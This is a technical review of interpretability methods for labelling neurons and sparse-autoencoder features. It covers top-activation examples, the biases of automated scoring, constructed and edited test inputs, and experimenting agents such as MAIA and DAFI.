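Many transformers produce a few activation vectors with extremely large values, often at the first token of a text. Later tokens attend heavily to these positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of activation variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

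This can take over a list of top examples. Write the vector at an outlier token as x = c + m u, where c represents the content, u is the outlier direction (of length 1) and m is very large. The activation along a direction v is then

⟨x, v⟩ = ⟨c, v⟩ + m ⟨u, v⟩

Suppose ordinary tokens never exceed 10 along v, m is 1,000, and the dot product of v and u is only 0.02. The second term alone is then 20, so outlier tokens will fill the top of the list whatever the texts are about, and the reader will look for meaning in whichever words happen to be there.

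Leaving out the first token is a common precaution. Paulo and colleagues discarded the activations at Gemma's start marker after learning that the SAEs had not been trained on them. But this doesn't work for every model. Without the first position, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other positions also have massive activations. A viewer could instead flag any token whose activation vector is unusually long.

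Outliers may also have influenced some labels on Neuronpedia. Its page for *np_max-act* listed 20 recent labels with short previews, four of which began at the start of a text. Two features from different layers, labelled "future" and "their", had the same preview, a four-word opening that contains neither word. These features aren't a random sample, and the previews are too short to prove the cause, but they are a reason to check whether such features respond to anything besides the beginnings of texts.

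The tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, also misleads readers. One feature on the same page is labelled "Bro", and its preview starts with the name "Brooks Kubik". The label is probably a fragment of "Brooks", though a reader might take it for slang. Another feature is labelled "0", and its preview contains "xe2x80x9c". This looks like the computer code for an opening quotation mark, written out as text by a faulty conversion, so the feature may respond to garbled punctuation instead of zeros.

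Language models can disagree about whether to label a feature by the word fragment it fires on or by the surrounding text. For a Gemma-2-2B feature whose preview described a study population as "non-consecutively included", one model wrote "con" and another wrote "science/tech". Showing token boundaries would help readers judge such labels. Spaces also need to be visible, because a token can consist only of spaces. Meng and colleagues replace such tokens with a written marker.

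### Measured effects on labels

Paulo and colleagues tested whether excerpt length affects the labels by giving the label-writing model examples of 16, 32 or 64 tokens. The median fuzzing scores were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.74, and the median detection scores were 0.74, 0.74 and 0.70. They conclude that length made no significant difference. But with about 500 features in their test set, chance should change the difference between two medians by only about 0.013 (a rough estimate from the spread of the scores), so the 0.04 drop in detection is probably real. Longer excerpts may lower the score because they contain more text unrelated to the feature.

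The number of examples had a similarly small effect. Raising it from 10 to 40 increased the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76 and the detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and raising it to 60 brought no further gain.

Despite these results, short excerpts may still mislead for some units. A median can stay the same even if a few features with distant triggers receive much worse labels, and Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to miss features that depend on longer contexts. The scoring may also fail to detect the problem. If the scoring model is given "Yes, on Tuesday" and the label "affirmative answers", it will correctly predict that the courtroom unit is active. Random texts seldom contain "Yes", so it will mostly be right about those too, and the label will score well without mentioning a courtroom.

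Limiting the length of labels also measurably lowers their scores, and *np_max-act* requires concise labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared instructions with limits of 15, 30 and 60 words on 2,240 features from 28 SAEs. Strict ranking accuracy, an automated score for labels, rose from 57.3% to 58.9% and then 60.2% as the limit increased. The gain is modest, and the language model often exceeded the limit, averaging 23 words per label when the instruction allowed 15.

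Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features of a large SAE (262,000 features) by hand on Neuronpedia, a public viewer. They found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the top examples of 155 features. Of the labels for the other 45, they judged 23 accurate and 22 inaccurate. They didn't repeat the check with longer excerpts, so it's unclear how many of the 155 had a pattern that the display hid and how many had none. They also checked only one SAE, and others may do better.

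Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows the same people the same units with 24 tokens of context and with 1,000, and compares their labels. Nobody seems to have measured how duplicates, colour scales or the omission of negative activations affect people's conclusions either.

### What to print beside each list

A viewer should show the corpus name and size, and list the input window and the display window separately. It should also show the ranking rule, how duplicates and first tokens are treated, and the range of the unit's activations, including negative ones. If some examples are drawn at random, it should include the sampling method, since label scores can change greatly between draws. Most of this information is the same for every unit, so it needs to appear only once on the site.

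Next to the examples, viewers should show the unit's activation at each peak, the share of tokens on which it is active, and the number of preceding tokens needed to keep most of the activation. For an invented feature, the note might read: "These are the top 12 of 36,864 texts from the Pile, ranked by highest activation. The model read 128 tokens, and the page shows each peak with the 40 tokens before it and the two after. We excluded the start marker and removed 31 duplicates. All examples use the same colour scale, from 0 to 9.2. The feature is active on 0.4% of tokens and is never negative. Seven of the 12 peaks lose more than half their activation if the model reads only the excerpt."

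## Labels written by language models from top examples

Language models write most of the labels in neuron viewers after reading some of each unit's top examples. Bills and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 and had a second model score each label by predicting the unit's activations from it. Researchers call the combination automated interpretability. It makes labelling hundreds of thousands of units practical, but a label can now be published without anyone having compared it with the examples.

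### From five excerpts to a score

Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which has five steps for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from its training data, and record the neuron's activation at every token.
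2. Pick the five excerpts with the highest activations.
3. Give them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with their activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give only the description to a second model, also GPT-4, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token of some new excerpts.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a:

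score = cov(s, a) / (σ_s σ_a)

If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 score 1, because scale doesn't affect the score. Predictions of 0, 10, 0 and 0 score −0.33.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were "not very interesting", and the "vast majority" of labels overall scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. Scores rose when GPT-4 was asked to come up with counterexamples and revise its label based on the neuron's activations on them, but people still wrote better labels.

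### Scoring on the top of the range

The score depends heavily on which excerpts the second model receives in step 4. Atkinson and Feucht say the scores are generally low on random text and more encouraging on a mixture of top and random excerpts. Random text is difficult partly because neurons activate rarely, so a small sample contains few activations to predict. Paulo and colleagues call the mixture standard practice. It saves money because simulating a unit on hundreds of excerpts would be expensive, but they acknowledge that it biases the score.

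To illustrate the bias, suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on song titles, 6 on dates and 0 on everything else. Song titles make up one token in 10,000, and dates make up nine in 10,000. The top five excerpts all contain song titles, so GPT-4 writes the label "song titles". Suppose the second model then applies this label perfectly, predicting 10 on song titles and 0 elsewhere.

Five new top excerpts and five random ones contain 640 tokens. With five song titles and no dates among them, the label scores 1. With one date it still scores 0.97, and there is only about a 2% chance of more than two dates. Over the whole corpus, the same label scores

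√(10² × 1 / (10² × 1 + 6² × 9)) ≈ 0.49

because nine tenths of the tokens that activate the neuron are dates. Ten random excerpts would be little use as a test, since 94% of such samples contain no song title. The predictions would then all be zero, which leaves the correlation undefined.

The interpretability illusion enters this procedure because the label and half of the test both come from the top of the activation range. The other half of the test consists mostly of zeros, which almost any narrow label predicts correctly. A high score is therefore evidence that the label fits more top excerpts than the five GPT-4 saw, but little evidence that it fits weaker activations. Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among Bills and colleagues' most confident labels.

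People who check labels against a viewer can be just as generous. In a study by Lee and colleagues, five of the researchers used the activations in OpenAI's viewer to rate GPT-4's labels for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. The labels averaged 4.4 out of 5. But when the team had GPT-4 write new labels for neurons from this group and scored those labels by simulation, the average was only 0.23. The weaker model they used for the predictions may have lowered the scores. Neurons picked for a high score also tend to score lower the second time, because some of the first scores were high by chance.

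### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests that require only yes-or-no answers. The table compares the two most common ones with simulation.

| Score | What the judging model reads | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a text | Predict the activation at every token |
| Detection | The label and several texts | Say which texts activate the unit |
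| Fuzzing | The label and several texts with marked tokens | Say which texts have the activating tokens marked |

For detection and fuzzing, the score is the share of correct answers.

A label can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Suppose a feature activates on "the" before the name of a ship, and its label is "the word 'the'". In the fuzzing test, the correct marks are on "the" and most of the wrong ones are on other words, so the label helps a lot in telling them apart. In the detection test, the label hardly helps, because nearly every English text contains "the".

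Tests with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts can also make a label look more useful than it would be on a real corpus. Suppose the judging model marks 90% of activating texts and 10% of the others as activating, so it scores 0.9. If the feature is active in one in 1,000 texts in the corpus, fewer than 1% of the texts the model marks as activating will activate it.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replace the single score with four measures:

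- *Clarity*: do texts written to fit the label activate the unit more than random texts do?
- *Responsiveness*: among natural texts, do those that express the concept activate the unit more than those that don't?
- *Purity*: do the strongest activations occur only on texts that express the concept?
- *Faithfulness*: how far can changing the unit's activation increase the share of the model's outputs that express the concept?

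The clarity and responsiveness scores compare every text that has the concept with every text that lacks it. If the text with the concept has the higher activation in a share P of these pairs, the score is |2P − 1|, so a share of 80% gives 0.6. The absolute value allows for neurons that respond to a concept with negative activations.

They applied these measures to the labels that Choi and colleagues had produced for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a label writer trained to achieve high simulation scores. The 10% of sampled neurons with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the whole sample in clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse in purity. Using the simulation score to find neurons with a single meaning would therefore have worked slightly worse than picking neurons at random. In the experiments with several corpora, label scores also varied with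 the texts used to calculate them.

### Faults in the examples

A label can be poor because of the examples, the model that wrote it, or the unit. The best way to find out which is to change one and keep the other two the same.

Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label each feature from 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens, and varied how they chose the excerpts. Labels written from top examples alone were often concise and specific. They described those examples accurately but missed many of the other texts that activate the feature. Labels written from a random sample of activating excerpts covered more of these texts, but sometimes described the strongest examples less accurately. Samples with equal numbers of excerpts from each tenth of the activation range sometimes produced labels too broad to be informative.

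For the invented neuron, a random sample of 40 activating tokens would include about four song titles and 36 dates, with only a 1.5% chance of no titles. Even with evidence for both meanings, the language model might still write "dates" and ignore the four exceptions, or look for something all 40 have in common and write "cultural and historical references". Better sampling makes a second meaning easier to detect, but the model also has to include both meanings in the label.

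Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect top examples account for. They set the channels of the image network ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each channel, they then ranked the images by mean activation and added up the absolute changes. The last column below divides each share of the effect by the share of images.

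| Images with the highest activation | Share of the channel's total effect | Effect per image, relative to the average image |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 1.5 |

One earlier labelling method used only the top 15 images, and another used only the top 100. Oikarinen and Weng exaggerate when they describe a channel's effect as spread "quite evenly" over all inputs, since a top image matters about eight times as much as an average one. But there are so few top images that over 98% of the effect comes from images outside the top 100. Adding up absolute changes probably makes the effect look more spread out than it is, because tiny helpful and harmful changes on thousands of images accumulate instead of cancelling out.

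The weaker activations can also have a different subject. One channel in the last stage of the network responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. To cover both, Oikarinen and Weng replace the single label with a weighted list of up to ten concepts:

predicted activation = Σ w_i P(concept i is in the image)

For this channel, the list begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. A further test replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network's output was preserved. The weighted lists scored more than three times as high as labels from earlier methods.

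Because top examples don't show a unit's effect on the model's output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels written from them with labels written from the tokens a feature promotes. They tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge read three sets of texts, each generated with a different feature amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

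Labels written from top examples usually did better on the input test than labels written from promoted tokens, and worse on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels from top examples passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, they passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57%. Giving the language model both top examples and promoted tokens generally improved results on both tests.

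Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read both labels for 100 Gemma features, considering only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the label from promoted tokens was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words about reputation, but they found no simple description of the inputs that activate it.

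Neuronpedia listed some features of Gemma-2 2B as "dead" because no text in its corpus activated them, so they had no top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these features and tried 1,600 prompts on each: 150 sentences written to fit a label based on the tokens the feature promotes, and 1,450 combinations of those tokens. They activated 576 features, or 31%. The rate was much higher in the residual stream (491 features, which the paper gives as 62%) than in the feed-forward layers (85, or 9%).

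The 576 features were evidently not dead; the corpus lacked text that activated them. It is less certain that the labels described them correctly. Nearly three quarters of the successes came from a two-token prompt, made up of the start marker and one promoted or suppressed token, and activations near the start of a text are often unusual. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some would also succeed by luck. Trying the same number of prompts made from random tokens would show how much the labels contributed.

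### Faults in the writing

A language model can also mislabel a feature when the examples are good. Puri and colleagues describe an SAE feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt. Its label was just "belt". The label scored well on responsiveness and purity but badly on clarity, because new texts about belts seldom use the idiom. The natural texts didn't reveal the mistake, probably because many of those that mentioned a belt came from the feature's strongest activations.

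Puri and colleagues had different models label the same set of SAE features to measure how much the choice of model affects the labels. Average clarity was 0.39 with the small Llama-3.2-1B, 0.54 with Llama-3.3-70B and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Increasing the number of examples from five to 50 raised average clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60. The format of the examples also matters more for weaker models. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote better labels from plain text followed by a list of the strongest tokens than from Bills and colleagues' long columns of numbers, but the format made no significant difference for GPT-4.

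He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give two examples of Neuronpedia labels that failed a test on new text. One of them labels a feature in Gemma-2-9B as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence written to fit this label, about putting a button in an HTML template, did not activate the feature at all. A sentence about the programming language Dart and its libraries activated it at 135.5.

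GPT-5 wrote a label for a feature in Llama-3.1-8B about third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The feature's activation was zero on a sentence with the verbs "checks", "signs" and "sends", but 12.4 on one with invented film titles such as "She Hates Paris". If the feature's top examples all contained "Hates", the label fit every one of them but was far too broad. A few examples in which other such verbs left the feature inactive would have ruled it out.

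The examples were partly to blame in both cases. Neuronpedia's highest recorded activation was 80.6 for the Dart feature, which the new texts exceeded by 68%, and 3.0 for the "Hates" feature, which they exceeded by more than 300%. The corpus evidently contained nothing close to the inputs that activate these features most.

He and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate their method, but their average results suggest that such failures are common. They tested labels for features in two layers of each of three models, measuring how often text written to fit a label activated the feature. For Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, the rates ranged from 16% to 38% across the six layers. Labels from GPT-5, a stronger model, did better in five of the six layers, with rates from 19% to 54%.

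Their own label writer had the highest rate in all six layers, between 27% and 58%. They trained it to prefer labels that led to texts with high activations, so it had practiced a task close to the test. The training scored each label only by the single strongest text, so it did not penalize a label for leaving out a second, weaker meaning. For the invented neuron, "song titles" would get full marks. Other systems let the writing model run experiments on the unit before it chooses a label.

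### Faults in the unit

Some units have no short, accurate label. Bills and colleagues tested this by changing the unit. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it and predict its activations, and then adjusted the direction to match the predictions more closely. After repeated rounds, the directions scored an average of 0.718 on the mixture of top and random excerpts, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 wrote the labels in both cases, so much of the reason for the neurons' low scores must lie in the neurons themselves. However, Bills and colleagues optimised the directions for this score, so the result doesn't show that the network uses them or that their weaker activations fit the labels.

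SAE features are also supposed to be easier to describe than neurons, but more features don't necessarily mean better labels. Using the same label writer, Puri and colleagues found an average clarity of 0.57 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.46 for one with about 65,000. They suspect that the larger SAE divides concepts so finely that the label writer can't describe the differences. If so, the label writer is partly responsible for the lower clarity, and the features themselves may have clear meanings.

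In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate faults in the features from faults in the models that label them, for all 16,384 features of an SAE on Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they collected 20 excerpts from across the activation range, along with labels written by three language models. Three experts each categorized between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on each expert's decisions categorized the rest. The table gives ranges across the three experts.

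| Category | Where the fault lies | Sorted by hand | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | | 47–58% | 45–51% |
| No coherent pattern in the excerpts | Unit | 18–24% | 43–46% |
| One concept split arbitrarily between two features | Unit | 13–30% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Label misses a shared word or word form | Writer | 3–7% | 0.4–7% |
| Label misses a shared topic or tone | Writer | 2–4% | 1–4% |

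In both columns, faults in the unit far outnumber faults in the writing. The exact shares for all features are much less reliable. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and weights each category equally. The experts' decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifiers' decisions scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The features sorted by hand weren't a random sample either, because the software steered the experts towards typical and doubtful cases.

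"No coherent pattern" is also a broad category. It may include polysemantic features with two or three clear meanings, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It may also include features whose pattern depends on text outside the excerpts, so an expert who finds no pattern hasn't shown that none exists.

When Kim and colleagues used score thresholds instead of experts, 58% of the features without a coherent pattern in the reference set were classified as well explained.

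Scoring one feature at a time can also miss a fault that involves two. One feature in the study activates on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has a separate feature. The label "references to 'state'" is accurate for that separate feature, and a label about words beginning with "sta" would fit every top example of the first. One of the experts noticed that the first feature skipped "state" only by reading the two lists side by side.

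## Testing a label with constructed and edited inputs

A label written from top examples is a hypothesis about how the unit responds to untested inputs. Several labels often fit the same list, because real texts combine many properties. If a unit's top ten texts are all questions about a song whose title is in quotation marks, then "song titles", "quotation marks", "questions" and "music" each fit all ten. More texts from the same corpus won't help much to distinguish these labels if the properties nearly always occur together there. A researcher can instead construct some inputs that contain the concept without the properties that usually accompany it, and others that contain those properties without the concept.

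### Taking a "song title" unit apart

Suppose someone has labelled this unit "song titles". If the label is right, the unit should activate strongly on a song title in any kind of sentence, and weakly on sentences without one, even if they are questions, contain quotation marks or mention music. If the rival label "quotation marks" is right, the unit should activate strongly on any quoted phrase. The researcher writes these predictions down, then builds 16 texts from one template, covering every combination of four choices: quotation marks or none, a question or a statement, a singer or a teacher, and "Hey Jude" or "cold soup" in the gap. The activations below are invented.

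| Text | With "Hey Jude" in the gap | With "cold soup" in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Did the singer explain "…"? | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| Did the teacher explain "…"? | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| The singer explained "…". | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| The teacher explained "…". | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Did the singer explain …? | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Did the teacher explain …? | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| The singer explained …. | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| The teacher explained …. | 1.2 | 0.1 |

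The effect of a property is the mean activation of the eight texts that have it minus the mean of the eight that don't. This is 8.1 − 0.8 = 7.3 for quotation marks, 1.3 for the song title, 0.2 for the question form and 0.1 for the singer. The label "song titles" therefore fails both predictions, since a title without quotation marks never exceeds 1.6 and soup in quotation marks never falls below 7.2. The list misled the reader because every quoted title in the table reaches at least 8.5 and every other quoted phrase at most 7.6, so quoted titles will fill all ten places if the corpus has enough of them.

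The effect of 1.3 is harder to interpret because "Hey Jude" differs from "cold soup" in its capital letters as well as in being a song title. The researcher should also try "Cold Soup", and then other titles and phrases.

Two texts that differ in only one property are a minimal pair. With four properties, removing one at a time from the strongest text takes four edits, while testing every combination takes 16 texts. But removing one at a time fails when either of two properties is enough to activate the unit. Suppose a unit reaches 9 on any text that is a question or mentions music. Removing only the question form from a question about music leaves the activation at 9, and so does removing only the music, so neither property seems to matter. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but ten properties would require 1,024 texts.

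### Curves drawn by a program

Images allow finer control, because a program can draw a simple concept in thousands of variants. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) did this for ten neurons in one layer of the image network InceptionV1, to show that these neurons respond to many kinds of curves and to little else. Top examples alone could not show this. Many of the images that most activate the neuron they studied in most detail are clocks, so a reader could just as well call it a clock detector.

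Cammarata and colleagues began with natural images. Cammarata sampled images from every part of the neuron's activation range and sorted more than 800 by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images without a curve. The groups separated clearly by activation. But strong activations are very rare, so the team also weighted each part of the range by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of this total. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and visualisations of what had activated the neuron revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had sorted as having none. This makes their explanation plausible, but the neuron could still be responding, more weakly, to something else in many of the natural images.

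The drawn images test the label more directly. Cammarata and colleagues varied the orientation and curvature of a simple curve and recorded each neuron's activation. The resulting *tuning curve* shows how a unit's response changes with one property of the input. Each neuron responded most at its preferred orientation. As the curve turned away from that orientation, the neuron's response fell and another neuron's rose. The curve's colour and whether the shape was filled made little difference. Simple drawings with no clock in them activated the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for natural images, so a clock isn't necessary for strong activation.

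Curve detectors also respond weakly to straight edges, which suggests a rival label, "any shape with the right orientation". Cammarata and colleagues tested this label by drawing angles. The neurons responded when one arm of the angle lay along the path of a preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle looked most like such a curve. They then drew a series of shapes that gradually rounded the angle into a curve, and the strongest activation rose with each step. Straight segments therefore account for part of the response, but roundness adds to it.

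A companion article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, used the same method to correct a plausible label for another group of neurons. These neurons respond where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one. This often happens at the edges of objects, but the neurons also respond to a change in detail where no object ends, so they aren't simply boundary detectors.

Drawn stimuli also let researchers compare units of different kinds. The curve neurons leave gaps between their preferred orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeated the test on SAE features and found curve detectors in some of these gaps. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used the drawings to check an explanation of how the neurons work. The researchers set the weights of an artificial network by hand, and the resulting neurons responded to the drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do.

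Natural images are still necessary because they can suggest inputs that a researcher would not think to construct. In the next layer of InceptionV1, one neuron seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds to curves at two other angles for no obvious reason. Its natural examples show the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, which led Cammarata and colleagues to describe it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

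### Deleting and replacing words

Text has no property like orientation that a program can vary smoothly, so researchers usually edit existing examples instead. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automated this for all 18,432 feed-forward neurons of a six-layer language model. For each neuron, they took ten of its 20 top texts from Neuroscope and processed each in four steps:

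1. Start with the token where the neuron peaks, and add the preceding tokens one by one until the activation reaches at least half its original value. Discard the rest of the text.
2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token and measure how much the activation falls.
3. Replace each important token with words that DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, considers likely in that place. Keep the new texts whose activation is at least half that of the shortened text.
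4. Combine all the texts into a graph that shows which tokens activate the neuron and which earlier tokens it needs.

The measure in step 2 is

importance = 1 − (activation after replacement / activation before)

so a token whose replacement lowers the activation from 8 to 2 has an importance of 0.75. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, but its description fits this version.)

The edits can reveal dependencies that are hard to see in a text of 1,024 tokens. One neuron depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on an earlier "idae" (the ending of scientific family names such as Gekkonidae) whose distance varies. Another responds to many unrelated tokens if they belong to a sequence that has occurred before, as in "ab … ab". Someone looking only at the highlighted tokens would probably conclude that this neuron has no pattern.

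Foote and colleagues then used each graph to predict where its neuron activates in the ten texts they had held back. They counted a token as active if the neuron's activation on it reached half the neuron's maximum. They then calculated the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of predicted activations that are real and R is the share of real activations that were predicted.

| Method | F1 in the first layer | F1 in the last layer |
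|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Table of activating tokens, ignoring context | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Table of activating tokens with the five preceding tokens | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both tables in every layer, so the edits find context that matters. The graphs perform much worse in the last layer, where 62% of their predicted activations were wrong on average. Foote and colleagues suggest that neurons in later layers respond to more abstract concepts, which a graph of exact tokens can't capture.

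These scores also cover only strong activations, because the held-back texts come from the same top 20. The replacements stay close to the original texts, so they can broaden a known meaning but will rarely reveal a second one. The procedure discards replacements that lower the activation by more than half, even though these show where the neuron's response ends. Because step 2 replaces one token at a time, it can miss two tokens that can substitute for each other.

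### Sentences generated from a label

A test can also start from the label instead of the examples. Huang and colleagues treat a label as a set of strings, and count it as correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no others. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label, to find activations it doesn't cover. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

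The error rates for the 300 highly scored labels correspond to an average F1 score of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels clearly contain information. However, a neuron's F1 score was almost unrelated to the score GPT-4's predictions had earned (a correlation of −0.1). Huang and colleagues tested only labels that had scored at least 0.8, and correlations within such a narrow range tend to be low, so this result is weaker evidence against the GPT-4 scores than it seems.

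Many of the incorrect labels are only slightly too broad. A neuron labelled "four-digit years" activates on 1959 but not on 2003. Another, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, activates on "themselves" but not on "herself". A third, labelled as responding to the names of scientists and artists, activates on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking. A researcher could use these failures to propose a narrower label and then test it on new sentences.

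Even 20 successes out of 20 would leave some doubt, because a neuron that activated on only 86% of the sentences that fit its label would still activate on all 20 about 5% of the time. A threshold of zero also counts an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 10. A higher threshold would exclude the neuron's weak responses to unrelated strings, but it would also turn some of the successes into failures.

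Huang and colleagues also combined neurons with similar labels, training a linear classifier to detect the concept from their activations. With one neuron, the average F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 for neurons chosen by label and 0.69 for random ones. The labels therefore helped little in choosing a group of 16, possibly because a trained classifier can detect many concepts from almost any group that large.

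Writing test sentences also shows how vague many labels are. One of GPT-4's labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Almost no result can count against such a label unless someone decides in advance what it excludes.

### Agents that design their own tests

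Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave the whole task to MAIA, a language model agent that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. According to Atkinson and Feucht, MAIA can retrieve a unit's top images, generate new images from a description, and edit existing ones. If the top images all show a dog on grass, for example, it can remove the grass, measure the activation again and revise its hypothesis.

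Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's labels with labels from MILAN, a method that labels a unit in a single step, and with labels written by people who had the same tools. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the unit and seven of unrelated images. A separate copy of GPT-4 then chose, from all 42 descriptions, the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. If a label is good, the unit should activate much more strongly on images from the first group than on images from the second. Pooling the descriptions helps because a label may then be tested on images that its own author did not think of.

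"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" also tests MAIA on artificial units whose correct labels are known. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels for these units to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to human-written ones. This is a stronger test than checking agreement with activations alone, although real units may be messier.

The experiments cost more than reading a list. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports spending about $65 to label 100 neurons of one image network with MAIA and about $116 for 100 neurons of another. These totals include second attempts for roughly 10 and 20 neurons, respectively, whose first run produced no label. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses the approach. It gives a version of MAIA a unit's top images, asks it to run small experiments with one to three new images or edits at a time, and makes it conclude after 25 rounds.

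Other researchers have applied similar tests beyond single units of a network. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) changes details such as the colour of a suit to find out which attributes affect an image model's scores. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Its method describes the images that most excite and most suppress a neuron, generates new images from the descriptions, and checks whether these have the predicted effect. It measures the effect in a "digital twin", a computer model of the animal's visual cortex, so the result also depends on how accurately the twin predicts the neuron's response to generated images.

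For language models, *From Input to Output* introduces an agent called DAFI, which studies SAE features and can revise its labels up to ten times. For each label, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature, as in earlier tests of published labels, and *boundary* texts on closely related subjects that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates the feature and B is the share of the boundary texts that doesn't, the score is

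2AB / (A + B)

A label that is much too broad might have A = 1 but B = 0.5, and would score 0.67.

DAFI can look up a feature's published examples on Neuronpedia, and it can also search without a corpus. It places each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary after the model's start marker, one at a time, and records which of them activate the feature. For one feature in layer 18, Neuronpedia had 45 examples, most of which peaked on "the". The vocabulary probe found 22 activating tokens, none of which occurred in these examples. They included "InThe" (with an activation of 40.3), "inthe" (29.0) and three Italian words for "in the", "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel" (15.3 to 21.8). Tokens from French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew fitted the same pattern. For another feature, in layer 6, a probe found that the PHP command "endforeach" was among the two strongest tokens in all six contexts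 tested, but it did not appear in Neuronpedia's examples.

A third feature stayed at zero for every token in the vocabulary. The agent then inserted "Despite" before each token and repeated the search. This time, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" (9.8), "flawless" (9.1) and "reassurance" (6.8). The tokens were the same in both searches, so the added word must have caused the difference. The feature may respond to something good that the sentence is about to qualify, but this is a hypothesis until someone tests it in full sentences.

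These three cases show what published examples can miss, but not how often they do. Over 100 features, labels that began with Neuronpedia's examples averaged 91.4% after revision, compared with 88.5% for labels that began with a vocabulary probe. Probing a single feature used an average of 0.59 million token positions, compared with 4.7 million for Neuronpedia's corpus. Probing all 100 features used 8.8 million, because the agent ran its follow-up searches separately for each feature.

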